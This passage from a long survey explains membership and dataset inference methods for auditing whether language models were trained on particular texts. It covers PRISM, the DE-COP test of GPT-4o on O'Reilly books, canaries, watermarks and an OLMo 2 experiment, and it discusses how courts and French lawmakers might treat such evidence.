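where c₁ is the text-only classifier and c₂ the combined one. If the text-only classifier separates a pair by 0.10 and the combined one by 0.16, the gain is 0.06. A t-test then checks whether the average gain is above zero. If the model never trained on the real endings, its scores should add nothing to what the text already gives away.

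This assumes that the text-only classifier detects every difference that the audited model can. The classifier is a tiny network trained on 2,000 snippets, while the audited model may have been trained on trillions of tokens and could be much better at recognising machine-written text. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by forcing the weights on the membership scores to be positive. Generated text tends to look more like a member than real text does, and the positive weights stop the classifier from using that reversed pattern as evidence of training.

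On the blog posts, the p-value was 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for unseen ones. With Pythia-1B on 16 sources from the Pile, every training set had a p-value of 0.04 or less and every unseen set had one above 0.05. The paper's text gives p-values above 0.1 for all the unseen sets, but its table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. Those four would be false positives at the 0.1 threshold that *LLM Dataset Inference* used.

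Zarzecki and colleagues tried the method on four sizes of Pythia, using collections the size of a typical benchmark, with 2,000 texts from each of four Pile sources. The generator had too little text to learn from, and the text-only classifier separated real from synthetic endings with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. The test missed all 16 training sets and wrongly flagged four of the 16 unseen sets, so always answering "not trained" would have been more accurate. When they switched to synthetic text that Zhao and colleagues had generated from nearly the whole of each source, the test found seven of the 16 training sets and flagged no unseen sets. A newspaper might have enough text to train the generator this way, but a novelist probably doesn't.

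Zarzecki and colleagues tested three methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic non-members to estimate what fraction of a collection a developer used, but so far only for image generators.

All these tests need token probabilities. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, need only generated text and permission to fine-tune. They fine-tune the model on part of the collection, measure how much its completions of the rest change, and compare this with the change for a collection it wasn't trained on. They expect a larger change if the model was already trained on the collection being audited. For the comparison collection, they suggest private documents or text written after the developer collected its training data. On GPT-3.5, their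 p-value was 0.00006 for books it had probably been trained on and 0.71 for books it hadn't. But those books came from BookMIA, where the unseen books are newer and a blind classifier separates the two groups very well, so the first result may partly reflect the books' dates. Their tests on random splits of the Pile are better evidence, with an AUC of 0.98 for Pythia-410M.

### Trying to show that a collection was not used

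As with single texts, a negative result from dataset inference doesn't show that a developer left the collection out of training. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran dataset inference on five collections that a model had trained on, and it detected two at the 5% level. They propose a separate test, PRISM, in which a low p-value is evidence that the model did not train on the collection.

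PRISM needs no held-out text. Instead it needs a reference model that can't have trained on the collection, such as an open model whose training data ends before the collection came out. The idea is that two models that haven't seen a set of documents will mostly agree on which ones are hard to predict, and that training on the documents disturbs this order. The steps are:

1. Score every document with Min-K%++ under the audited model and the reference model, and rank the documents by each set of scores.
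2. Make a copy of the reference model and train it on the collection, while also teaching it to imitate the audited model's token probabilities. The copy approximates an audited model that has seen the collection.
3. Compute Δ = ρ(reference, audited) − ρ(trained copy, audited), where ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.
4. Resample the documents 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of samples in which Δ is zero or less.

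PRISM classifies the audited model as not trained on the collection if it agrees more with the untouched reference than with the trained copy. In the main experiment, four Pythia models that had not been trained on any of eight collections all had p-values of 0.0002 or less. Shetty and colleagues then trained Pythia-410M further on the collections, mixed with six billion tokens of other text. Its p-values were all above 0.1, so the test never wrongly classified it as not trained on a collection.

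PRISM's results depended heavily on the choice of reference model. With either of the two smallest Pythia models as the reference, it wrongly cleared the further-trained model for three of the four collections tested. The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, but an auditor of a commercial model would have to use a reference that is far weaker than the audited model and trained on different data. As with placebo models, there is also no suitable reference for text older than the first language models.

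A more basic worry is that training may barely change the order of the documents. The further training in this experiment was recent and had a strong effect, lowering the rank correlation with Pythia-1B on Wikipedia text from 0.84 to 0.25. Documents used only once, early in a large model's training, would change the ranking much less, and PRISM could then clear a developer who had used the whole collection. Shetty and colleagues also say the test can't handle a collection that a developer used only in part.

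### OpenAI's models and O'Reilly's books

One audit of commercial models did use later books as non-members. Rosenblat, O’Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books that puts samples online and keeps the rest behind a paywall. They used DE-COP, a method that turns membership inference into a multiple-choice quiz and so works without token probabilities:

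1. Take a paragraph from a book and have a language model write three paraphrases of it.
2. Show the audited model all four versions and ask which is the book's exact text.
3. Repeat with the options in different orders, because models tend to favour certain positions.
4. Average the share of correct answers over the book's paragraphs. Guessing would give 25%.
5. Compare the averages for books that the model may have trained on with those for books published after its cutoff.

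GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82 on the paywalled text. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised paywalled text less well and did relatively better on the public samples. GPT-4o Mini showed no sign of recognising either. Rosenblat and colleagues take these results as evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on paywalled books.

For GPT-4o, only five books served as non-members. The comparison is between books, so having thousands of paragraphs doesn't make up for this. If the other 29 books all counted as possible members, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.65 to 0.99 for the AUC. No single book could get a rank-based p-value below 1/6 (about 17%), even if it outscored all five non-members.

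Parts of two of the five books were also online before the cutoff. If GPT-4o trained on those parts, its scores for the supposed non-members would be too high, which would lower the AUC. This overlap therefore can't explain the finding, though it leaves the audit with only three clean comparison books.

Differences in date are a more serious problem. Comparing a paragraph with its own paraphrases partly controls for difficulty, but a model trained on a lot of text about a subject may be better at detecting a paraphrase that gets a detail slightly wrong. Technical books go out of date quickly, and GPT-4o's training data would have included far more about the software in a 2020 book than about a tool released after its cutoff. GPT-4o could therefore do better on the older book without having been trained on it.

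Rosenblat and colleagues' main check on whether the books' age alone could separate them is a test of GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o. If age were enough, the smaller model should also have separated the books, but it did not. This rules out some crude explanations, such as paraphrases of older books being easier for any reader to spot. It is weaker evidence against an effect of familiarity, because a small model has less knowledge of every subject and may be unable to apply it in a quiz like this. They also reran the comparison with false cutoff dates, which should separate the books just as well if only age matters. With so few books, this check could easily miss a moderate effect.

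The auditors also had a stake in the result. Tim O'Reilly, the second author, founded the company whose books they tested, and the work came from the AI Disclosures Project, which he helps run at the Social Science Research Council. He wrote for O'Reilly Media that he had urged OpenAI's Sam Altman to consider a system that would trace and reward the sources behind a model's answers, and that he never heard back. This doesn't make the AUC wrong, but it makes it more important that someone without a claim against OpenAI repeat the test with more than five later books.

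## What the result proves to a court or regulator

Rosenblat and colleagues concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on paywalled books. A publisher making that claim in court has to convince a judge, and the developer will look for any other explanation of the scores behind it. Zhang and colleagues use the term "training data proof" for evidence that would convince a third party. They argue that membership inference can't provide such proof for a large commercial model, however good the scores become.

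### Two false positive rates

An auditor who sets a threshold with post-cutoff text keeps the model fixed and varies the text. If f is the audited model, S the membership score and t the threshold, the auditor measures

error rate across texts = share of later texts x′ with S(x′; f) > t

A court wants to know how likely this particular text, x, would be to clear the threshold if the developer had left it out of training. That keeps the text fixed and varies the model:

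error rate across models = chance that S(x; f₀) > t, where f₀ is a model trained without x

To make "trained without x" precise, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer has collected x and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. All the other data stays the same, so if x is deleted, whether the test wrongly flags it depends on randomness in training. Measuring how often this happens would require training many new models without x, which is as impractical as training LiRA's reference models.

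The error rate across texts can be very different from the error rate across models. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model trained without the text x has a loss on x of 0 or 1 with equal probability, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. The auditor flags any text with a loss below 0.5. This flags none of the later texts, so the error rate across texts is 0. But the auditor would flag x for half of the models that never saw it, so the error rate across models is one half. Collecting more later texts wouldn't reveal the problem, because their loss is always 1.

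The example matters much less if the candidate is drawn at random from a pool of similar texts. If one text in 1,000 behaves this oddly, the auditor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing it and then a 1 in 2 chance of a false flag, which adds only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate. Zhang and colleagues accept that the rank-based p-value, which ranks the candidate against the rest of its pool, solves this problem when the candidate is drawn at random. But a rights holder isn't drawing at random if they pick a work because the model's output suggests it was trained on that work.

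### What publishing a text does to other training data

Even a perfect set of comparison texts may not be enough, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary history of *Harry Potter* in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne, a name about as common in Britain. The Leo Osborne version would seem an ideal non-member because it has the same plot, style and date as the published book, but only the published book would have influenced other people's writing.

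If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, a model trained on the rest would still predict the published version better than one with Harry renamed Leo, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. A fair comparison would require replacing Harry with Leo everywhere on the web, adjusting everything the books have influenced, and training the model again.

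Post-cutoff text has the same weakness, as in the example of the old and new detective novels. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their book as evidence. A model could also have learned enough to summarise the book from the book's Wikipedia page.

The objection matters most for famous works. A local news report that nobody quoted has much less influence on other text, although other newspapers may have covered the same event.

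### Random strings planted before publication

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid these problems, none of which needs text from after the cutoff. One is a canary, a random string that the author hides in a text before publishing it. The procedure is:

1. Make a set X of strings that are all equally suitable, such as 1,000 random codes.
2. Draw one at random, hide it in the web page's code, and keep the others secret.
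3. Once the model is out, score every string in the set and rank them from highest to lowest.
4. Conclude that the model trained on the page if the planted string is among the top k.

The false positive rate is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of strings in the set. To prove this, suppose the developer did not train on the planted string, so the model doesn't depend on which string the author drew. For any such model, at most k strings can rank in the top k, and each had a 1/|X| chance of being the one the author planted. The planted string therefore has at most a k/|X| chance of being in the top k. This bound holds for every model the developer might have produced, so it also holds on average over them. The author doesn't have to know anything about the training data.

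If the planted string ranks fourth out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.4%. A random nine-digit number allows a much smaller p-value because there are a billion alternatives.

One string that appears once may not leave enough of a trace to reach the top of its set. A newspaper could instead plant a different, independently drawn string in each of 100 articles. If the model had trained on none of them, each string would have a 50% chance of landing in the top half of its set, and the chance that 70 or more would do so is about 1 in 25,000. Such a result would show that the model trained on some of the articles, but not which ones.

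Canaries have to be planted in advance, and they require a trustworthy record of the draw, such as a sealed list of all the strings, held by a notary. The planted string must be meaningless, so that nobody repeats it except by copying the page, but it also has to survive the developer's data cleaning, which may remove meaningless codes and hidden page elements. If another site copies the page and its string, a positive result still shows that the text was in the training data, but not where the developer got it.

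### Watermarks and long extracts

A watermark spreads the random signal through the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the author uses a language model to write or reword the text with slightly more green tokens than usual. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to favour the same green tokens, and the author can calculate how likely that preference is to arise by chance.

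Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage that would normally contain about nine green tokens but contains 28, which would happen by chance with a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. That calculation detects the watermark in the passage itself. A model trained on watermarked text among much else would show a far weaker preference for green tokens. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected such training when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark, but 5% of LLaMA 3's 15 trillion tokens would be 750 billion tokens, more than any newspaper has published. Watermarking would also require authors to let a language model choose some of their words.

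Neither canaries nor watermarks can help detect training on a novel published in 2015 without them. The author could add a canary to a new edition, but it would detect only training on that edition.

Long verbatim extraction is the only one of the three that works for text already in circulation. The auditor looks for a prompt that makes the model reproduce a long passage. If P is the set of prompts the auditor tries and U the set of plausible outputs, Zhang and colleagues estimate that

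FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

If each token in a 50-token passage had only two equally plausible choices, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible outputs. Even after a million prompts, the chance of matching the passage by luck would be about one in a billion. Carlini's *Privacy, Copyright and Generative Models* calls the probability of such a match by chance "astronomically low".

The estimate assumes that all the outputs are about equally likely. It fails if the passage is predictable from the prompt, such as one that counts upwards from five after "1 2 3 4", or if the auditor puts the passage itself in the prompt. Successful extraction rules out only coincidence. The model may have learned the passage from a long quotation in a review, or from near-copies, as in the experiments where models completed passages that researchers had deleted from their training data. A failed attempt is weak evidence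 that the text was not in the training data, because a model can train on a text without being able to recite it.

### A controlled test with OLMo 2

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026) describes an experiment that can be used to check some of these objections. Researchers repeated the 50-billion-token second stage of training for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. They could compare their model with the developer's, which had processed the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document had been in the earlier training data.

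Chance alone had a small effect on scores. When two runs used the same data in a different order, the average log probability per token of an unseen document typically differed by about 0.0075, while training on a document once raised its average by 0.0221. The unpredictable text in Zhang and colleagues' example therefore looks like an extreme case. However, both runs started from the same checkpoint, so the comparison leaves out any variation from the first four trillion tokens of training.

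The log probability of research papers that the model had never seen rose by 0.0421, probably because most of the inserted text was other research papers. Training on a paper itself added only 0.0232. This shows that a model can become more familiar with a text without training on it, though the case differs somewhat from the *Harry Potter* problem because the inserted papers weren't about the unseen ones.

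The researchers then tested how well an auditor could identify the inserted documents. With no second model for comparison, the best score had an AUC of 0.566, and none found more than 1.6% of members at an FPR of 1%. Subtracting the document's log probability under a reference model helped, depending on how closely the reference resembled the audited model. The last column gives the number of matched pairs that a test of a whole collection would need for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% level:

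| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoint from before the second stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

An outsider could download the public checkpoint. The middle reference requires the developer's data and a training run, and no real auditor would have the last one. Even with that last reference, the test identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. Adjusting for how much the difference varied from token to token raised these figures to 8.8% and 2.94%.

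With the unadjusted score and a 1% FPR, the share of accusations that would be correct depends on how many of the candidates are members:

| Members among the candidates | Correct accusations |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

A flag is useful but weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds of membership by only 3.8. If a judge already thought, from a crawler's logs for example, that membership was as likely as not, a flag would raise the probability to 79%. That would meet the usual US civil standard of "more likely than not". But the conclusion would rest mostly on the logs, and the 79% is right only if the 1% error rate applies to the candidate.

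Some texts are easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each source, the test found 52% of short forum posts. It found 79% of research papers that appeared eight times, although that threshold depended on the highest score among only about 100 non-members. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

Like dataset inference, the result for collections depends on well-matched non-members. When the test compared 13 unseen research papers with forum posts, it wrongly reported training more than 99.9% of the time.

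### Paraphrased training data

A developer can also make an audit less likely to succeed by rewording its training data. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer who may have done this, and a judge. The prosecutor has a text and can query the model. The judge can't see the training data and must set a threshold for the membership score. Ertan and colleagues argue that evidence is reliable only if the verdict stays the same when the text is reworded without changing its meaning.

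They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on documents from five Pile sources, using either the originals or paraphrases. To make the paraphrases, a language model wrote three versions of each prose passage, and their software kept the one that best preserved the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. A stricter version also removed headings, names, numbers and dates. They then ran eight membership scores on the original documents. These are the results for Wikipedia with LoRA, where the best score was one that compares the text's loss with its loss under a second model:

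| Text used for fine-tuning | Average AUC | Best AUC | Best score's TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.90 | 16.4% |
| Paraphrased | 0.60 | 0.75 | 7.3% |
| Paraphrased, with structure and facts removed | 0.53 | 0.57 | 2.0% |

The models seemed to learn about as much from the paraphrases as from the originals. Other language models graded their answers to questions about the material. Models trained on paraphrases averaged 52.8, compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals and 47.8 for those without fine-tuning. Paraphrasing was less effective when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters, and AUCs stayed between 0.7 and 0.8.

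Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own for copyright audits. Their experiment supports this mainly for negative results. Paraphrasing hides members but doesn't cause false accusations, so a court has no reason to distrust a high score on that basis if the auditor has otherwise justified it. A developer also has to copy a book to paraphrase it, so a rights holder could still have a claim even if the audit finds nothing. The experiment also used three passes over the fine-tuning text, which makes the original signal much stronger than a single appearance in a large training run would.

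### What courts have considered

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a copyright case based on a membership inference test. Ertan and colleagues note that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the court could examine the training material itself. It compared 2,830 questions in that material with Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal points and found strong circumstantial evidence that 2,243 of the summaries had been copied, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

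Authors without such access can struggle. Morgante (2025) reported in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma* that a federal judge had dismissed a group of authors' direct infringement claim, and asked how rights holders can prove use when the datasets are secret. Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026) that in April 2026 a California judge let another group's direct infringement claims against MosaicML and Databricks proceed, after finding that the plaintiffs had adequately linked the copying of their works to the training of the companies' models. The plaintiffs only had to allege that link adequately at that stage and did not yet have to prove it.

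The Mosaic defendants have since challenged an expert who tested whether a model had memorised works, complaining that he had prompted ChatGPT and repeated its answers (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). In August, authors in what appears to be the same case defended the expert's method (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026). The dispute concerns memorisation testing rather than membership inference, but an auditor's expert would face similar questions. Under *Daubert*, the 1993 US Supreme Court decision that Ertan and colleagues use as their starting point, a judge may consider a technique's known or potential error rate. An auditor could report the error rate on texts written after the training cutoff, but the other side would ask whether that rate applies to the disputed text.

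Evidence that a developer trained on a collection may also fail to settle the question a court has to decide. Chang argues in a note for a New York University law journal that courts can't certify most proposed class actions seeking actual damages from AI developers, partly because they would have to establish separately whether the developer used each work. The OLMo 2 experiment suggests this would be hard, since 13 pairs could be enough to detect training on a collection, but the same scores identified few individual documents. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) proposes that judges instead ask whether a developer's training decisions substantially increased memorisation. The paper demonstrates this approach on Pythia, whose data is public, so a court would need the developer's cooperation to apply it to a commercial model.

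### Using an audit to demand records

An audit that can't prove membership might still be a good reason to make the developer check its records. French legislators have taken this idea furthest. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition*, a legal editorial, reports that the French Senate voted unanimously on April 8, 2026 for a bill that would create a presumption of use. Under the text the Senate adopted, a civil court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if a single indication made this plausible, unless the provider proved otherwise. The indication could come from the system's development, deployment or output.

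In its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on legislation, found no constitutional obstacle to the bill and said that technical expert reports and scientific articles could serve as indications. The presumption would cover use, not infringement, and a court could order an expert examination that protects trade secrets. Maurel (2026), the National Assembly's rapporteur for the bill, argues for it in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* and says that memorisation should count as an indication. AI companies object that they can't find one work among billions of pieces of data, but he answers that keeping track of the data is their responsibility. He also quotes a European Parliament resolution from March 2026 that calls for a similar presumption when developers are not fully transparent.

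Neither document names membership inference, though a report on such a test would seem to qualify as technical expertise. If it does, the required strength of evidence matters, because publishers who test thousands of works will get some false flags. A developer with searchable records could easily rebut claims based on false flags, but one without such records might lose cases over works it never trained on. Thevenot (2026) objected in *Amendement N° AC15* that one plausible indication was too low a standard and proposed requiring several serious indications that agree.

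The bill is not yet law. A committee of the National Assembly adopted a compromise amendment on November 18, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026). The full Assembly ran out of time to debate the bill the next day, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

Data protection authorities already have a use for membership inference, though for assessing privacy rather than copying. EU data protection law doesn't apply to an anonymous model, so a developer may claim that nobody can obtain personal data from its model. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* explains that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, wants them to consider membership inference when they assess such a claim. A presentation by the EDPB (2025) lists resistance to membership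 inference attacks among the things to test, alongside the developer's documentation and any audits. An authority that obtains the training records can choose members and held-out texts from the same period, so it doesn't have to rely on text from after the cutoff.
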